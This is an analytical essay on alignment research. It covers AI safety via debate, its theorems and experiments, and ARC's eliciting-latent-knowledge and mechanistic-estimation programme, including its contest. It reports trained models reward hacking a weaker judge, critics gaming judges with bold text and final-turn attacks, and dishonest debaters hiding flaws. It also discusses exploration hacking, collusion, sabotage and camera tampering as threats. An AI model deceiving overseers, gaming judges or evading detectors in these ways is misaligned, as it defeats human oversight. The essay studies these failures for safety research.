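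Counting primes illustrates the method. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also give a count for each half of the range. The true counts are 95 below 500 and 73 above, so if hers add up to 169, at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and the process repeats. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done a few additions and one test instead of a thousand tests, and doubling the range would add only one round. If Alice had given the true counts from the start, Bob would have had no error to point to.

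Bob can always find the wrong half because the theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and did not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. Their bridge principle is that real judges and trained debaters behave enough like the ones in the model. For this to hold, people have to decide the final points correctly, even when they would rather believe something else. Training also has to produce debaters that play almost optimally, and an honest debater has to be able to find the lie in an opponent's argument.

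"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. When the judge saw six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest program had to name its digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if it didn't.

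### A flaw that neither side can find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano then organised debates between people about physics problems too hard for the judges. *Debate update* (2020) reported that dishonest debaters at first did well by being evasive or using ambiguous words. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop this. One new rule, cross-examination, lets a debater question a copy of the opponent that was saved earlier in the debate and doesn't know what has happened since. In theory, this extends debate beyond PSPACE to a still larger class called NEXP. But the researchers found no rule that would stop another tactic, which they called obfuscated arguments.

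A dishonest debater who uses this tactic gives an argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. For example, a quick test convinces both debaters that a very large product of two primes is not prime, but neither has an efficient way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably say which could also factor the number.

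Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might see through this particular argument, but as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct a less obvious one for every physics question they had studied. In formal logic, the debater can simply pick a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and defend a false answer by asserting A and "if A, then the answer". Exactly one of the two assertions is false, and neither debater knows which. If the debater defends each assertion in the same way, seven rounds of splitting produce 128 assertions, only one of which is false.

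Suppose a dishonest debater splits a false claim into 100 steps, all of which must hold. One is flawed, and settling any of them would take a long argument of its own. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can say only that each step has a 1% chance of being the bad one. A judge who checks one step at random catches the flaw 1% of the time. The judge would have to check 95 steps to catch it with 95% probability, so checking at random saves almost no work.

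The judge can't reject long arguments that may hide a mistake without also rejecting honest ones. In a debate about a correct 100-step argument, one side says every step is sound, the other says there must be a mistake somewhere, and the step the judge checks turns out to be fine. If one of the 100 steps were wrong, the judge would still see the same thing 99% of the time.

The theorem was still true, but its assumption of unlimited computing power had turned out to matter. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which are roughly those with a proof short enough for the debaters to write out in full. Their evidence from people was qualitative, consisting of sample arguments without failure rates. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this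 systematically. The factoring example, however, doesn't depend on how people behave.

### Two repairs and their assumptions

Barnes and Christiano expected that judges could still trust an argument if it was short enough to search, or so robust that only many flaws together could overturn it. Theorists later proved theorems for both cases.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) covers arguments that debaters can write out in full. One debater writes out every step so that a person could check it, the other disputes a step, and the judge looks only at that step. The paper proves that an honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is, so a person might read only a few sentences of a long legal contract. The paper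 also formalises one of its main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs.

In the 100-step example, the dishonest debater would have to expand each step until a person could check every line. The honest debater would search all the lines, find the flaw and show it to the judge. The repair therefore assumes that debaters can produce the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that they may be unable to, because an AI system may reach an answer by a short route when the version a person could check is far too long to write.

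*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returned to splitting claims into parts. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each and doesn't have to find a false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge, and Alice earns a reward if she was right about the direction of Bob's error.

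If an argument has 100 steps and one hidden flaw, Bob says that each step has a 99% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. If she picks a step at random and says that Bob's figure is too low, she gains 0.01 when the step is true, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 when it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't, on average, tell from the truth, and that he needs only moderately more computation than she does. The computation he needs rises exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so each claim has to be split into only a few parts.

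Bob can use the same estimates against a correct 100-step argument, and an honest Alice can then show only that he is off by one percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

Suppose Alice claims that most studies show a drug works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In the chain of 100 steps, if one step chosen at random is made false, each step has only a 1% chance of being changed but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 100. An honest prover with a stable argument wins, but one with only unstable arguments loses even when they are correct. The protocol therefore fails by rejecting true claims rather than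 by accepting false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this by arguing that people should distrust any argument that depends precisely on many imprecise judgements.

### How far any protocol can go

The first version of the prover-estimator theorem was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, theorists at two American universities who had not co-written the paper, found the error. They corrected it by using each subclaim's probability on its own, and became co-authors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which they published with Brown-Cohen in October 2026, gives a simpler protocol. It relies on the fact that stability is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that complexity theorists had already studied for other reasons.

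In the new protocol, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, Bob can demonstrate this and win. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he works out from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there. Suppose Alice says 66 of 99 papers support her claim and the majority decides. If her claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so a random pick from those 66 finds an error about a quarter of the time. If she relies on only 50 of the 99 papers, a single error could overturn her conclusion, and Bob can object.

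When the sensitivity is at most ρ at each of *d* levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 repetitions would catch a lie with 95% probability. Searching the whole tree, with 99 papers at each level, would mean checking about 9.5 billion claims. The guarantee is also stronger than that of prover-estimator debate, which protected against a dishonest Alice only on average over questions, and only if Bob could adapt to a strategy she had already fixed. Honesty is now each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does.

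Li and colleagues also proved that nobody can do much better under the same assumptions. If Bob and the judge can ask for human verdicts but can't see how people reach them, they need on the order of ρ^*d* verdicts between them. A claim that depends on all of 100 separate steps has a sensitivity of 100, so new rules for the debate won't help. Li and colleagues conclude that theorists who want to go further must stop treating human judgement as a black box. They think it implausible that the best-known method for doing so would work on people, because it would mean reading the code behind a person's judgement.

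### Does watching a debate help the judge?

Most experimenters have asked a simpler question than the theorists, namely whether debate helps a judge answer correctly, and the results up to 2024 were mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. In 2022, short debates did not help people with a reading comprehension test. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues gave debaters a text that the judge could not see, and debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges in this setting. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text the same year, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Hiding the text tests whether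 debate helps a judge who knows less than the debaters, but the agenda also needs debate to help a judge who reasons less well.

Carro and colleagues' own experiments had no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated an unfamiliar technology, one arguing for a true statement about it and the other for a false one. Each had three turns of at most 100 words. The 507 human participants each judged only one case, and the researchers arranged for about half to begin with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The table gives some of the main results.

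| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several people, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate helped people, although 57.6% is still a poor score for choosing between two statements. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant, but in most other settings AI judges did not improve nearly as much as people did. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate also helped people judge claims about COVID-19, but AI judges that imitated human personas did better, with 78.5% correct against 70.1% for people. The judge's ability may explain part of the disagreement between these results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak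 judge?* that on code, logic and mathematics, debate beat consultancy only when the weak judge was above a certain level of capability.

### Training debaters to win

The debaters in these experiments were not trained to win. But the 2018 proposal is a training method, and a system trained to persuade a judge may learn to fool it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear gain in judge accuracy from such training. Experiments with stronger models followed in 2026.

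Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results. When the judge graded each solution without a debate, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked early, then fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic that attacks the solution before the judge decides.

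Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without it. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues care more about the stability than about the extra two points, because on a task without known answers, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked and they should stop training.

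The critic also learned to cheat. In a post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques full of bold type and capital letters, in which the critic insisted that the solution had a catastrophic flaw. When the researchers put no limit on the length of critiques, the critic won on almost every problem and accuracy collapsed. They had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer, which may also have kept out some useful criticism.

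Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on Debate Games*, saw similar behaviour in other models. Solutions became more accurate during training, but the judge also increasingly rejected correct ones. In longer debates, the critic learned to agree with a solution, then denounce it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, which selected the best of many attempts instead of training a model, found that extra rounds made judges harder to fool. But improving the solver against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both sides. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having any critic at all, rather than from the contest between equals that the theory describes.

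*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate. Both roles began as copies of a one-billion-parameter language model, the questions came from a reading comprehension test, and a stronger model judged the final subclaims. The prover did not learn to argue truthfully. It exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or the two settled into uninformative exchanges. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the equilibrium in the theorem and the strategies that training finds, and they deny that scale alone explains the failure. But even before training, the small estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so the experiment is weak evidence about what larger models would do.

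### What the safety case still needs

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what would have to be true for debate to make a particular system safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a stated setting. Here the system does research inside an AI company, and the risk is that it will sabotage the work, for instance by producing false results. The argument rests on four claims: the system has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest in use because developers continue to train it, and the setting can tolerate a few mistakes.

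The theorems support only part of the step from good debating to honesty. They show that if debaters reach an equilibrium and have stable arguments for the truth, nearly all their answers will be correct. No theorem shows that training will reach the equilibrium. A debater might fail to explore some strategies, perhaps deliberately. This problem is called exploration hacking, and a post about the sketch lists a solution to it among the key assumptions. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda uses mathematical guarantees to establish what happens given enough resources, and needs other evidence to show that training converges.

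The theorems also assume that human judgement is reliable. Carro and colleagues cite recent work showing that a dishonest debater can win if judges make systematic errors, which is one reason they tested groups of judges. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, both systems must also be trying as hard as they can to win, since two systems that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. They therefore propose starting debate training before models are misaligned enough to collude, but no theorem establishes when that is.

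### Progress or retreat?

Lakatos would ask whether the repairs predicted anything new or only protected the theory from the problem Barnes and Christiano found. There is a good case for calling the repairs a retreat. In 2018 debate could in theory settle every question in PSPACE, whereas the 2023 protocol covers only arguments that debaters can write out in full, and the 2025 protocol covers only stable ones. The stability condition excludes the arguments that caused the problem, and Barnes and Christiano had already said that robust arguments would be safe. They also believed that many important decisions can't rest on arguments that are short or robust enough, and nobody has shown otherwise.

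The most successful training experiment did not use the repaired protocols. Kenton and colleagues' debates consist of a solution and a critique, sometimes with a rebuttal, without splitting claims into smaller ones. The aim has changed too. Irving and colleagues hoped both debaters would learn to tell the truth to a human judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton use an AI judge, leave people to design the rules and audit the results, and accept that the critic may lie as long as the solutions improve.

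The case for calling this progress is that the repairs produced knowledge nobody had in 2020. The stability condition led to a better protocol and to a proof that every protocol of this kind faces the same limit, so it was more than an arbitrary patch. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) reached a similar condition while trying to do without debate, because they doubted that developers could count on having two equally capable systems of which one is truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* proves that a single system can convince a judge of a result, provided that the result would survive a small share of wrong answers from the people consulted. Li and colleagues point out that this robustness is a special case of low sensitivity.

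The sequence is therefore progressive as mathematics, but it can't yet be called progressive as a theory of AI systems because its most distinctive prediction is untested. That prediction is that obfuscation should work when a conclusion depends on every one of many steps and fail when the evidence is redundant. None of the experiments above compared the two cases, though researchers could do so with present models.

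The precise protocol made it easier for outsiders to contribute. Chen, Li and Xun used tools from their own field to find a mistake in a published definition and then improve on the result. Experimenters needed even less preparation, because the rules of the basic game take only a few lines. Carro and colleagues, most of them based in Argentina, could test it on hundreds of people without using any complexity theory, whereas newcomers to infra-Bayesianism had to learn the formalism before they could contribute. But because experimenters could work without the theory, the two groups could diverge, and they now mostly study different games. If complexity theory proved to be the wrong language for debate, the proofs would lose their relevance to AI, but Kenton and colleagues' training results would still hold.

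## The Alignment Research Center: from an open question to a specific bet

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, began with an informal question, whereas debate had rules that people could play by from its first paper. Over four years, ARC's researchers replaced the question with a mathematical claim. Christiano now thinks they could find out fairly soon if the plan built on that claim is failing.

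### Eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to tell people what it knows. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through cameras. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the cameras. The AI might know the diamond is gone while the owners see nothing wrong.

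The owners could train a "reporter" to read the AI's internal state and answer questions about the vault, but only on cases where they know the right answer. A reporter that passes on what the AI knows would do well on these cases, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe. Their answers differ only when the cameras fool people, and the owners can't supply the right answer in those cases.

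In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for training methods that would produce the honest reporter. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but nobody solved the problem. Entrants did not have to learn a formalism, and ARC's researchers judged each proposal by trying to think of a case where it would fail. ARC had committed to a goal but not to a formalism, so its verdict on each proposal depended on which failures the judges could imagine.

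### Heuristic arguments

Later in 2022 Christiano, Xu and Eric Neyman proposed a language. They started from the way mathematicians estimate things they can't prove, which is to treat events as independent until they find a reason not to. For example, about one number in 14 near a million is prime. If the primality of *n* and *n* + 2 were independent, both would be prime about once in 190 numbers. But the two are linked, partly because *n* + 2 is odd whenever *n* is. Correcting for this and similar links raises the estimate by about a third, to one in 145. Such pairs thin out so slowly that the estimated total grows without limit, which suggests that there are infinitely many. Mathematicians generally find this argument convincing, though it is not a proof.

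ARC hoped to write arguments like this in a formal language and find them automatically for neural networks. While developers trained a network, a second process would build an explanation of its behaviour. People would not be able to read the explanation, but an algorithm could use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output too rare to appear in tests. An algorithm could also use it for mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging an output that looks good for an unusual reason. A picture of a diamond in front of a camera would be such an anomaly, so the plan could still answer ARC's original question.

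The plan now centred on a mathematical object, an estimator that takes an argument and returns a best guess, but it still had no standard for how good the guess should be. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, acknowledge that ARC had no benchmark for judging its progress at this stage. The plan was also hard to explain. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, volunteered to write public accounts of it but kept putting this off because he could never present the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu.

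### The matching sampling principle

Neyman and colleagues supplied a benchmark in November 2025. They begin with a simple scheme for making a model safe, in which developers build a detector that marks each output as catastrophic or not, search for inputs likely to lead to catastrophe, and train the model to avoid it. A clever model might fool the detector. Even with a perfect detector, developers would have to estimate how often catastrophes occur, and if catastrophes are very rare, running the model on random inputs is far too slow.

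Knowing how the system works could make this much faster. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^(−18). Someone who could only run the model would need about 10^18 samples to see one, while someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition's probability from about a million samples and multiply the results, using about 3 million samples in all. Multiplying is correct here only because the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. An estimator therefore has to use the network's structure to determine how the conditions are related.

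The matching sampling principle sets a minimum standard for such estimators, which is to do at least as well as random sampling. Let M_θ be a network with parameters θ. An estimator G receives θ, an explanation π of the network's structure and a tolerance ε. The explanation may be no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size. If someone runs the network on 1/ε² random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of a single output. The first version of the principle held that for every kind of network there is an estimator that, given the right explanation, meets these two bounds:

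running time ≤ O(Time(M_θ) / ε²)

(G(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var_x[M_θ(x)]

The estimator also had to be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure.

This version was trivially satisfiable, because the explanation could contain the average output and the estimator could copy it. Neyman and colleagues repaired it by splitting the input into a context *c* and a remainder *x*. The estimator now has to be accurate on average over random contexts:

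E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

The same explanation has to work for every context. If the context is 100 bits long, there are about 10^30 averages, far too many to list, so the explanation has to help the estimator compute them.

"Mechanistic" still has no definition. Neyman and colleagues illustrate it with a network whose known structure suggests an average output of 0, but which outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct its figure for those 100 inputs but keep estimating 0 for the rest until it had an explanation of the pattern. Random sampling meets both bounds, so the principle would be trivially true without the word "mechanistic". Because the word is undefined, ARC's researchers have to decide case by case whether a method counts. They consider their shared sense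 of the word firm enough to guide their own research, but outsiders have no definition to apply.

A further version of the principle is about finding the explanation. It holds that for any training procedure there is an explaining procedure that tracks the training, takes about as long, and produces a good enough explanation. If the two procedures took equally long, safety would double the compute needed for training.

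The principle gave ARC a numerical target to beat, and several older aims became less central. Matolcsi reports that ARC had already set aside its attempt to formalise heuristic arguments for all of mathematics. Anomaly detection has since become a lower priority too.

### Results on random networks

ARC first tried the principle on random halfspaces, each of which is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The task is to estimate what share of all directions lies inside *k* of them at once. Each halfspace contains half of the directions, so assuming independence gives 2^(−*k*). For two halfspaces that is a quarter, but the true share is a third if their defining vectors are 60 degrees apart. ARC's algorithm captures much of this overlap by adding one halfspace at a time and keeping a polynomial approximation of the region so far. Neyman and colleagues reported that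 it is competitive with sampling, and that related methods work for random logical formulas and for a random matrix's permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant.

The next problem was closer to AI. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple neural network in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) considers networks with random weights, as they are before training. The paper's algorithm takes the weights of one such network and estimates its average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network.

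The algorithm tracks the distribution of values through the network using cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a normal distribution. The algorithm starts with the input's cumulants, which are known exactly, and approximates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, up to a maximum order *K*. It returns the mean at the output. A higher *K* gives more accuracy in wide networks but requires more computation.

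For a network of width *n*, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε², as long as the required squared error is no larger than about 1/*n*², so in wide enough networks it is faster than sampling by a factor that grows with the width. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions instead of the usual ones, and its guarantee holds on average over random weights, not for each network.

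In experiments with networks 256 neurons wide, the advantage over sampling shrank as depth increased. With the same amount of arithmetic, the best versions had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error for two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth for four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once *K* reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows roughly as (*L*/*n*)^*K*, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, so doubling the depth would multiply a third-order method's squared error by eight.

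The test most relevant to safety concerned rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a four-layer network so that each output was 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output a small probability. Their algorithm used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network. For events with a probability of about two in a million, which so few runs would almost certainly miss, its typical error was under 30%. It was more accurate than every other method they tried for probabilities down to about two in a hundred million.

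All these networks were untrained. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, and this worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as the weights stop being random. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the results to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimator after each training step, which he expects to be much harder.

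### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these algorithms. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC concedes that its own methods break down as networks get deeper. It also strongly expects that the best possible algorithms for the task will avoid sampling entirely.

Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random MLP and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. Under AIcrowd's rules, the program has a fixed budget of arithmetic operations, enough in each phase so far for roughly 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The score is the mean squared error, reduced for programs that use less than their budget. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, and may use language models as much as they like. ARC planned a $100,000 prize pool. AIcrowd's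 *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* added $50,000 and raised the depth from 8 layers to 32, keeping the width at 256.

Sampling did better than ARC had expected. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's survey of the published entries, traces the trouble with other methods to small errors in the estimated means, which accumulate from layer to layer without fading. The gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32, where the method also became unstable. Another entrant found that multiplying the second-order estimate by 0.992 cut its squared error to about a third, but nobody could derive that number from theory. The teams at the very top of the leaderboard published nothing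 about their methods.

For Phase 2, AIcrowd switched to networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and said it did so to make cumulant methods more competitive. The switch cut the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, which is a large change if the conjecture about *L*/*n* is right. The four-layer networks on which ARC's algorithms had easily beaten sampling also had a ratio of 1/64. *Everything we tried*, by the contestant 504aldo, describes a third-order cumulant method that reached about tenth place using a quarter of the budget.

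Phase 2 closed on 17 October. Leaderboard positions are provisional because AIcrowd decides the prizes for accuracy by running each team's chosen program on new networks. The number of teams is unclear, but one Phase 1 entrant examined 1,405 graded submissions.

Phase 1 is evidence against ARC's expectation about this task, though not strong evidence against the principle. The principle is that a good mechanistic estimator exists, and a few weeks of searching can't show that none exists. Wu and colleagues had already listed very deep networks as an open problem. Moving to wider networks probably made Phase 2 a better source of ideas for ARC, but it also made the test easier.

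The contest still shows what ARC gained by narrowing its question. In 2022 its researchers had to read and argue about every proposal, whereas in 2026 a program could score the entries. ARC still decides one kind of prize itself. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* reserve this prize for the method that ARC thinks most improves understanding, and state a preference for mechanistic methods over ones that rely heavily on sampling.

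### Christiano's case for a falsifiable bet

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026 after working on AI safety in the US government. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He presents ARC's plan as the most promising single backup in that case.

The plan rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of this kind. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Gradient descent, the standard training method, finds a network's behaviour by adjusting its weights in many small steps, so a similar search might find the explanation.

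He sees about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, and argues that few projects of similar size offer as much. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months (between February and August 2027), because the bet is now "specific and falsifiable".

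The first bet is hard to falsify, because an unexplained behaviour may always have an explanation that nobody has found. The second is easier to test, since researchers can measure whether the resources needed to explain networks grow faster than those needed to train them. Christiano wrote in a reply to readers that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training. He also admitted that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks. AlgZoo is ARC's collection of tiny models, one of which has only 432 parameters, and explaining them would be "a huge milestone". Popper would have asked what result would lead ARC to abandon the whole agenda rather than one method, but Christiano did not specify one.

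Matolcsi recalls that people at ARC used to give the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of working. If that is accurate, narrowing the agenda has not made ARC's leaders more hopeful, but it may let them find out sooner whether their approach works.

Christiano has since joined OpenAI's board. In a November interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Other groups have moved away from aims like ARC's. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to fully understand networks to work that could help with safety within 18 months.

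### A former employee's objections

After leaving ARC, Matolcsi published three critical posts with its support. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended them to readers. Matolcsi's biggest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside a network. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and no analysis of its weights will reveal why those events happened. Anyone explaining the network has to take some facts of this kind as given. But if they could also take as given that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, the explanation would be useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi knew of no way to decide which facts can be taken as given.

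He also doubted that the search for explanations would look in the right places. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but hasn't learned that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might run out of compute rediscovering Newton's theory before reaching the part of the model that plans deception. Explanations that appeal to goals are also a problem, because "The AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the picture equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

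In 2025 an ARC researcher first replied that a formal framework for explaining neural networks would probably be useful even if the larger plan changed. After more thought, he conceded that no realistic application could avoid the problem of facts like "Obama" following "Barack", because any dangerous model would have learned from real-world data. But he thought this problem looked no harder than formalising explanations, and he expected it to become more concrete once ARC had done that.

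ARC gave a bolder answer in 2026, after Christiano's return. In a purely computational setting, such as a game of chess against a known program, ARC now commits to explaining everything. If a chess model is 96.2% less likely to win after losing its queen, the estimator should derive that figure more accurately than someone could by playing out a similar number of games. The estimator may take as given only facts about data from the outside world, preferably simple ones. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also thinks it no longer has to limit the search, because a single explanation, about as large as the network, should cover all the structure the network has learned, and the estimator can work out the remaining details as it gets more computing time.

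This reply makes the agenda easier to refute, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure on chess by calling the value of a queen a brute fact. It also makes the agenda more ambitious, as ARC acknowledges, and postpones separating facts about the world from facts about the model. Matolcsi responded that he was no longer close enough to the work to judge.

### What outsiders can work on

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer divided the plan into five parts. Some can be stated much more precisely than others.

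| Part of the plan | Is there a precise problem? | Can outsiders take it on? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimators for random networks and other computations | Yes, apart from the word "mechanistic" | Yes, academics can each take a type of computation they know |
| Finding structure as training adds it | No, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example | Simple worked examples would help |
| Handling real-world data | Partly, as a series of bounded technical questions | Not yet, they need too much background |
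| Something to align the model to | No | Few people know both ARC's methods and the wider field well enough |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | No | Nobody at ARC can yet spell out how it would work |

The first part produced the theorems and the contest. Winer writes that ARC still learns something important from each new type of computation, and he imagines handing out problems on transformers, Turing machines and condensed matter physics. Such problems make it easy to bring in mathematicians who have never thought about alignment. But these mathematicians could solve them for years without getting closer to trained networks, the kind of drift Lakatos saw in Carnap's work on urns.

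Whether ARC avoids this depends mostly on the second part. A finished network may be impossible to analyse. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the code reveals more than running it would. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. Winer describes the thinking on this as half-baked and says that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag". No one at ARC has come closer to saying what would count against the plan before it reaches large models.

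Real-world data raise a different problem, since nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people ask for help with homework. Winer proposes learning about the inputs by sampling while analysing the model mechanistically, because training may have shaped the model, but not the world, to look good to the model's overseers.

### Does the testable part matter for safety?

The principle guarantees less about rare catastrophes than its motivation suggests. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is 10^(−18) and the estimator has time for a million runs. The variance of the output is also about 10^(−18), so the principle allows a squared error of 10^(−6) × 10^(−18) = 10^(−24). An estimator that always answered zero would have a squared error of only 10^(−36), so it would meet the standard while giving no information about the catastrophe. The same is true of any event whose probability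 is much less than one divided by the number of runs allowed.

Neyman and colleagues acknowledge the gap, but hope that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained ones, because trained networks have a lot of structure to exploit. This hope is the agenda's bridge principle, and proving the matching sampling principle would not establish it. The rare-event experiment supports it for random networks, where the algorithm gave useful answers about events that sampling would have missed. There is no comparable result for trained networks.

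Even an excellent estimator would estimate only what developers specify. Christiano explained to a reader that it would never report that a model is trying to take over. Developers might instead use it to estimate the probability that an incident would look terrible if they investigated it, and that estimate should jump when a takeover attempt begins. This fails if the model can also hide the evidence from the investigators. Anomaly detection was supposed to cover that case by detecting when everything looks fine for the wrong reason. Winer lists it as optional, but without it or a substitute, the plan has no protection against a model that can fool its detector.

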